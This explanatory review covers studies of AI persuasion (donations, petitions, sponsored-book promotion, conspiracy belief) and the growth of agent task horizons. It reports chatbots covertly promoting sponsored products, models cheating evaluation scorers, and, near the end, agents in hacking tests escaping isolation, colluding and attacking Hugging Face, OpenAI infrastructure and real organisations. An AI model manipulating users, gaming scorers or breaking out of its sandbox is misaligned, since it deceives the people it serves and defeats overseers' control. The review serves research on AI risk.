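The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and many took part in several. AI's lead held in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but people who would refuse such a conversation might react differently. Participants could also change their policy ratings without any personal consequences.

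### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity, while a control group discussed a non-political topic.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

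This is impressive because the canvassers knew the charity and had raised money for a living. But the task was an unfamiliar version of their job, with far less money at stake than in AppcoUK's real campaign, which brought in about £36 per donor.

### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

Researchers can't assume that people act on their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested, with 14,779 people in Britain, whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

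A conversation with AI increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the results do not show whether AI is better than people at getting signatures.

The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. They calculated the average effects on support for the petition and on signing it for each of the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and for each of the eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rise together perfectly, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

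These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they do not show that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether they sign. They also come from very few data points. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The strategies had similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to find.

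The results for individual strategies are more convincing because the researchers assigned them at random. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies got 23.7 points, and helping people make a concrete plan for signing got 21.2.

One likely explanation is that the two effects involve different people. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Supporters may just need someone to ask them to sign and show them how, rather than another fact about factory farming.

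AI's lead over debaters seems to depend on the number of claims it makes, and making more claims did not help with petitions, so that lead doesn't show how good AI is at producing action. Yet Claude had more than three times the canvassers' effect on donations, compared with less than twice their effect on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had given it a different prompt for the donation experiment, telling it to explain what an individual gift would achieve. A model can evidently be good at both tasks, but the prompt that works best for changing opinions may not be the best for producing action, so a test of opinions may understate the danger.

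An election campaign may gain more by getting its supporters to vote than by converting its opponents, and a study that measures only opinions would miss most of that gain.

### Selling a product

Companies already have a strong reason to use AI persuasion, since a chatbot that recommends products can favour the ones whose makers pay. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. Software secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

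| How people chose | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

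The neutral chatbot did little better than the search page, so the large increase came from the persuasion rather than the chat format. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books without a warning, and 15% did when it also tried to hide the promotion.

Much of this is manipulation in the sense used here, because people did not know the adviser was working for someone else. The models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but praise did not predict which conversations succeeded. Raising doubts about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly were better predictors. A shop assistant can do the same, but Salvi and colleagues did not include human sellers. Their experiment therefore shows that AI beats a search page, not whether it beats a human seller.

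The choice also mattered little to most people. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, about two thirds took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as anyone else. The experiment tested only whether a chatbot could steer people between novels they might enjoy equally, which is much easier than selling them a bad pension.

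## How long belief change lasts

A few research teams have followed up with participants weeks or months after their persuasion experiments, and the results differ widely. In one experiment the effect had not faded after two months, while in another more than half of it had disappeared after a month.

### A conspiracy theory, two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could talk Americans out of believing conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. The model summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't describe an actual conspiracy theory or who rated their belief below 50, which left 774 people in the first study.

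The model, which had been given the person's evidence and rating, then argued against the theory for three rounds. The control group talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group.

Ten days later, 631 people rated the same sentence again, and 529 did so after two months. Among those who returned, belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −2.24 to 2.31, so a loss of more than about 2.3 of the 16.8 points is unlikely.

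The people who dropped out might be the ones who went back to their old belief. Costello and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the missing 14% had reverted completely, which still left an effect of 12.7 points. But 14% is close to the dropout rate at ten days, and at two months about 32% were missing. If we make the same pessimistic assumption about all of them, and everyone else kept the full change, the effect would be about 0.68 × 16.8 = 11.4 points, or two thirds of its original size.

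The conversation also weakened people's belief in theories it didn't cover. For those they had already believed, the drop was about 6 points larger in the treatment group than in the control group, and the difference was still 5.3 points after two months.

Costello and colleagues followed up only their first study, so the durability of the effect was not tested in their second, which had 1,553 participants and reproduced the immediate effect at 12.3 points. Most believers also remained believers, since only 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, made this objection in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, arguing that the longings that draw people to such theories remain after the conversation. If so, belief should gradually return. It had not done so after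 two months, though that is a short time for a belief someone may have held for years.

### Policy opinions after one month and ten months

Changes in opinion on British policy faded much faster. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their views again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o or read a 200-word message it wrote. The figures compare the same people's views at both times.

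| Treatment | Immediate effect | Effect after one month | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| Second conversation, on another issue | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 42% |
| Written message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |

The first conversation was initially almost 3 points more persuasive than the written message, but a month later the difference was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. If that holds generally, immediate ratings overstate the lasting advantage of chatbots over leaflets.

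In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in their experiments with debaters and canvassers. Of the 4,055 people whose policy opinions they had measured, 2,782 rated the same issues again, five to ten months (typically ten) after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

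The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and almost a third of the participants did not return. But people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and AI's lead of 1.5 points persisted after several corrections for dropout.

People telling researchers what they seem to want to hear may explain part of the effect that disappeared, but it can't be the only cause of an effect that lasts for months. Hackenburg and colleagues also thought AI's effect might fade faster than that of human persuaders, because AI's long, rapid messages leave people little time to weigh the claims, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last as long. They found no sign of this. AI's effect fell to 14% of its original size and the human persuaders' effect fell to 5%, although the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's influence lasts longer.

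The effects of human persuasion do not necessarily disappear within a year. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations, including Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), which studied door-to-door canvassing. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments had to type to strangers about policies they had not chosen, which may have made their effects less durable than those of their usual work in person.

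In a follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and decided how much to give to Save the Children, this time without a conversation. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision.

### Working out the rate of decay

If an effect loses the same proportion of its size every month, its decay is exponential, and a single follow-up is enough to calculate its half-life, the time in which it halves:

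half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(1 / s)

Here t is the time since the conversation and s is the share of the effect that remains. With 14% of AI's effect remaining after ten months, the half-life is 10 × 0.693 / 1.97, or about three and a half months. The true half-life is probably a little shorter, because some people answered after only five months.

| Experiment | Time of follow-up | Share left | Implied half-life |
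|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% | At least 9 months |
| Policy, levers study | 1 month | 36% to 42% | About 3 weeks |
| Policy, expert study | About 10 months | 14% | About 3½ months |

The nine months in the first row assume the largest loss within the 95% interval, 2.3 points out of 16.8.

The two policy results don't fit a single exponential curve. With a half-life of three weeks, AI's 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to less than a thousandth of a point after ten months, but 1.9 points remained. With a half-life of three and a half months, 82% of the effect in the levers study would have remained after a month, about twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

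Decay that starts fast and then slows would fit both. Suppose 40% of an effect is left after one month and 14% after ten. The half-life over those nine months is then about six months, compared with about three weeks in the first month. This could happen if many people soon forget most of what they heard, while a smaller number adopt an argument as their own. Chen and colleagues' experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants also fits a fast start, since about 5 points of its 13-point effect remained after five weeks.

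However, the experiments differed in more than the timing of the follow-up. The expert study used mostly newer models with a better prompt, and its conversations were longer, typically 14 minutes against about nine in the levers study. The longer conversations may have produced more lasting changes. Each experiment also measured its policy effects only once after the day of the conversation, so neither shows how those effects changed over time. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same kind of conversation and randomly assign each person to a follow-up after one, three or ten months.

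### Why the conspiracy result might have lasted better

Costello and colleagues think their effect lasted because people considered the arguments seriously. They draw on a psychological theory that persuasion tends to last when people think carefully and to fade when they respond to superficial cues such as emotion or group identity. The policy conversations were also full of facts and arguments, but their effects faded anyway, so this explanation is incomplete.

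The kind of belief may matter more to how long a change lasts. Whether a government staged an event is a question of fact, and someone who learns that their main evidence is false has a lasting reason to doubt the theory. A policy opinion depends on weighing many considerations. A person who comes to favour a road charge after hearing about air quality may change their mind again a week later after reading about its cost to small businesses, without forgetting or rejecting anything the chatbot told them.

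What people hear afterwards may also affect how long a belief change lasts. Costello and colleagues had a professional fact-checker examine 128 of the model's claims, and 127 were true. Someone who gives up a false theory will find that most reliable sources agree with their new view, whereas someone who changes their mind about tax will keep meeting people who disagree. If this is why the effect lasted, the conspiracy experiment is weak evidence of how long a false belief would last after a chatbot talked someone into it. Costello and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI persuades equally well for true and false claims.

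Tailoring is another possible reason. GPT-4 Turbo answered the evidence that each believer had given. Some conversations in the levers study were also personalised, which added less than half a point to the immediate effect. Rebutting someone's own reasons could still change their beliefs for longer than a general argument with the same immediate effect, but the one-month results do not separate personalised conversations from the rest.

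The way participants were selected explains the size of the drop in conspiracy belief better than it explains how long the drop lasted. All participants initially rated their belief at 50 or above, so their ratings had plenty of room to fall. People selected for high ratings also tend to give lower ones the next time regardless, but this would have lowered the control group's ratings too, and those hardly changed immediately after the conversation.

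Two more recent studies also report lasting effects, though they followed participants for only two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 participants, found that conversations with AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations after 14 days, with no detectable decay, but the estimate is uncertain enough that about half the effect could have faded. A half-life of three weeks would have removed 37% of it by then, so the result is compatible with both no decay and the rapid decay of policy opinions.

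*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is weaker evidence. About 50 people talked to a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgments and to a neutral one. The difference between the two chatbots' effects was slightly larger after two weeks than on the day of the conversations, but it was barely statistically significant (P = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers.

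There is even less evidence on how long the effects of manipulation last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative conversations with 1,035 people and found that beliefs moved by an average of nearly 16 points in one direction or the other. It measured beliefs only immediately afterwards, and it says the shifts could reflect "transient compliance". Experimenters usually have to tell participants about a deception when the experiment ends, so it is difficult to find out how long a manipulated belief would last in someone who never learned the truth.

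### What repeated conversations could do

Barnes argued that the effect of each conversation with a chatbot doesn't have to last if people come back before it has gone. Whether the effects then build up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 8 points and a constant share of the total survives from one month to the next. The table shows the total effect just after each conversation.

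| Conversation | 40% survives each month | 82% survives each month |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Second | 11.2 points | 14.6 points |
| Third | 12.5 points | 19.9 points |
| Sixth | 13.3 points | 30.9 points |

The 40% column is close to the one-month result for policy, and the 82% column corresponds to a half-life of three and a half months. At 40% retention, the total never rises above 13.3 points and drops to 5.3 before each new conversation. At 82%, it would eventually pass 44 points. Of two persuaders with the same immediate effect, one could therefore be several times more dangerous over a year, depending on how much people retain.

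The assumption that every conversation adds another 8 points probably overestimates the effect. The people who are easiest to persuade move first, and a chatbot may run out of good arguments. Familiarity can also make people less trusting, as in the quiz experiment, where Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as the questions went on. But a companion chatbot that someone likes might gain influence over time, and a second conversation could remind people of arguments they were about to forget.

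*Talk2AI* (2026) collected data that could help show whether later conversations add to the persuasive effect of earlier ones. Each participant talked to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about the same topic over four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. The dataset contains more than 30,000 turns of conversation and measures of persuasion for each session. A stronger test would randomly assign people to have one conversation or several, then contact everyone months after their last one. Many participants in the expert study had more than one conversation, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things to test next.

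### Changed minds and finished tasks

Opinions shifted by persuasion partly drift back, and opponents make their own case, so someone who wants to keep public opinion where they have pushed it must keep paying for conversations. A program written by an agent still exists a month later, and the next task can build on it. An immediate shift of 12.9 points is therefore less secure than a completed eight-hour task.

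The difference is smaller when a persuaded person does something that can't be undone. Save the Children still received the extra 21 pence per person that Claude raised, although Claude's influence on people's generosity had disappeared by the follow-up. A fraudster needs a victim to believe a story only until the money arrives. If an AI persuades an engineer to copy a secret model to an outside server, the engineer's later regret doesn't undo the copying. And the effects of a finished task can sometimes be reversed, for example when a company changes stolen passwords or restores files from a backup.

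Elections are somewhere in between, because a vote is final but the belief has to last until polling day. With a half-life of three weeks, a conversation a week before the vote would keep 79% of its effect, and one three months before would keep about 5%. A campaign could avoid most of the decay by talking to voters in the last few days, but it would have to reach all of them in that time.

Decay also reduces how much progress in persuasion adds to lasting belief change. At the rate found in the levers study, growth in model size adds about 1.1 points a year to the immediate effect. If only 14% of that remains ten months after a conversation, the lasting effect grows by about 0.15 points a year.

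## How fast autonomous task length is growing, and what agents do outside tests

Growth in model size seems to add about a point a year to AI's immediate persuasive effect. The time horizons of leading models grew about 3.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some record-setting models, starting with GPT-4.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
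|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1¾ hours | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After |
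| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too near the limit of the tests | After |

The first five values come from a table that METR published in January 2026. In March METR corrected its estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%, so Opus 4.5's horizon may be closer to 4¼ hours. That cut is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the width of the intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the figures for Opus 4.6 in April. The result for Mythos Preview followed in May, and METR warned that measurements at that level are noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

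METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to the usual 50% success rate, Astra's horizon is around 40 hours.

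That is faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. Early in 2026, a METR staff member predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A month later, the same person responded to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Astra, released in September, is already close to 40 hours, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

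### Why the doubling time depends on the starting year

Published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

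The first three come from METR's January table. They describe the same series, and the doubling time is shorter for later start dates because growth was slower in the early years. A line that starts in 2024 leaves out the slow period, but it is fitted to fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result can change its slope. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and none for the doubling time since 2024.

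The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's old suite and 89 days on the enlarged one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. These revisions shorten the average doubling time over the 29 months between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

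These differences shift forecasts by about two years. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is seven doublings from the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026. At the growth rate since 2019, agents would reach it at the beginning of 2030. With a four-month doubling time, they would reach it in the second half of 2028, and at the growth rate since 2024, at the end of 2027.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts, may explain why growth sped up. Developers began using much more of it around 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics. If it is the main cause, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the computing budget and developers can no longer easily multiply its use. The November reading of 3.6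 months shows no such slowdown yet.

### Estimates near the top of the scale

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little basis for an upper limit. The interval of 5 to 66 hours spans a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" and said he was not exaggerating.

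A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the number of long tasks. Suppose a model attempts 31 unrelated tasks of equal length and passes half. The standard error of its pass rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) ≈ 0.09

Near 50%, a difference of 0.09 in the pass rate changes the log odds by 0.36. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 from the earlier two-hour example gives 0.6 doublings. A 95% interval extends about twice that far, or 1.2 doublings, so the true horizon could be 2.3 times the estimate. With 14 tasks, it could be 3.4 times the estimate. METR's results for Opus 4.5 are similar. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

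The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR was already building when it wrote its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). It noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculations took people eight hours or less. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. Having three people attempt each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work, even if none of them failed. METR also lacks the capacity to test every new model, so one that would set a record may go untested.

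Cheating causes a different kind of uncertainty. A model cheats when it gets the automatic scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR estimates the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, at 11.3 hours if the runs in which it cheated count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

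No rule for counting runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting such a run as a success exaggerates the model's ability, because cheating does not show that the model could have done the work. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have succeeded without the shortcut available. Excluding it may leave only the easier tasks, because models may cheat mostly on tasks they cannot otherwise do. Testing on more tasks would not settle which rule to use. The problem is not limited to METR, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability in 2026.

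### Hacking

AISI measures task length in hacking, using a suite of tasks that it calls narrow. It reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every few months, that the doubling has become faster, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. A second organisation has thus found fast exponential growth with its own tasks. This support is only partly independent, because both suites consist of well-defined technical problems, the kind developers can most easily train on.

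AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. These tests are closer to a real operation than separate exercises are, because each step builds on the last. On a 32-step range, a model first completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later test had 6 successes in 10 runs. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

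The step from no complete attacks to three is more informative than the step from three to six. With only ten runs each, two agents that both succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons, purely by chance. To complete even one attack, an agent must get through every stage, and an attacker who can try several times does not need a high success rate.

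The ability also spreads quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. At four months per doubling, someone with a downloaded model is one or two doublings behind the leading companies, and no company can cut off their access.

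### Open-ended research

METR lists ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses the list to argue that the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or become a serious danger. A program can score every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement about what a good answer would be. None involves other agents, whether as colleagues or opponents. Few make the agent ration a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake. An influence campaign or a long fraud would differ from these tasks in all four ways.

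A rise from 3.5 minutes to many hours on any fixed kind of technical task is a large change in ability, so Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from the measurements. But the list is a good reason to test less tidy work directly, as researchers did several times in 2026.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, whose prediction about the limits of persuasion came up earlier, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

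Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division between technical work and judgement. They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can finish every technical step of a project and still produce a result that an expert would reject. An automatic scorer might have missed that.

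A third test used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The result is easy to score but hard to improve. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes how METR used the contest to compare agents with people by cost. Using interviews and an AI model's estimates, METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed.

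METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

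This result is consistent with a horizon of 16 hours or more, because the best agents achieved what takes a person about 16 to 24 hours. They fell behind people at larger budgets, where progress depends on finding ideas that nobody has tried. People also spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so the human figure already includes a lot of failure. METR considers its human cost estimate very uncertain, and an error in it would change every model's horizon.

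### What agents achieve inside AI companies

The largest body of evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which reports how often the company's agents completed tasks that its own researchers gave them from January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose, but in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

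OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with success rates for agents working on their own. The rates varied widely by the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

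OpenAI's success rates allow an estimate of the time horizon for real work. The calculation below sets the length of every task to the geometric midpoint of its group's range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two resulting points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
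| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents became much better at long tasks, which flattened the curve, but the curve implies little improvement in their reliability on short ones.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, focuses on the 80% success rate and concludes that well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon at nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many AI tests, are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Those estimates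 use the rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, so the gap is widening.

Part of the gap comes from whose working times are used. Naam acknowledges that METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the material, and that a field expert might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's tasks come from people who know their own systems. If its estimated times reflect that knowledge, a tenfold allowance would shrink Naam's factor of 33 to about three. At the 50% rate, Astra's working week is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, and the same allowance would remove nearly all of the difference. Ten is the top of the range, though, and nobody has measured how much faster experts are on OpenAI's tasks.

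The allowance affects every month equally, so it cannot explain slow growth. The data are the weak point in the evidence for slow growth. If the March success rate on the longest tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for that month would have been nine minutes, and its growth to 16 minutes would no longer look slow. Naam used more detailed figures than these two groups, but any 80% horizon far below the length of most tasks will be similarly sensitive.

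Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that this may account for part of the improvement. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would inflate the gain. Or they may have started giving agents harder jobs of the same length, which would hide part of the gain. Testing each new model on a fixed set of real tasks would separate improvement in the models from changes in task choice.

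Naam is right that agents are much less reliable in real work than you would expect from a chart of 50% horizons, and this matters for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. His evidence against exponential growth in agents' abilities is weaker.

OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in a survey preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. But the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said people came up with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the same team said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents are contributing more to research, but until recently almost all of their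 work was implementation.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

If agents can do a useful share of AI research, they could speed up the growth in their own task length. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt to find out whether this is happening. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Rodriguez summarises the result in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If both guesses are correct, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier.

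Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Critics in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also point out that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR ruled out greater computing power as the explanation, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

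Another limitation of the estimate is that METR measured Anthropic's progress largely by its models' scores on well-specified tests. The assessment is therefore evidence that agents do real work that raises the next model's scores, but weaker evidence that the next model is better at work without a clear score. Test scores could improve more than performance on such work if agents mostly speed up research that raises those scores.

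### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service it used to train its models, and it later paused part of its training for two weeks.

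In the break-in, the agents' success at hacking carried over from artificial exercises to a real target, a technology company, which counters one objection to the test results. The agents also worked together for several days without human direction, although METR's main suite doesn't test cooperation between agents.

The attack does not provide a time horizon. Nobody has published how long a skilled team would have needed for it, and hundreds of agents that each do a short job are not equivalent to one that can do a long job. The number of agents also makes the success rate unclear, since a few may have done the difficult parts while most contributed little. The agents were not especially stealthy either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, although OpenAI took until 20 July to recognise that its agents were probably responsible.

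AISI had its own incident during a routine hacking evaluation, when agents took what it calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its follow-up in October examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. The agents' persistence matters for the comparison with persuasion. A single bad command could be an accident, but continuing over many steps takes the same ability that a time horizon measures.

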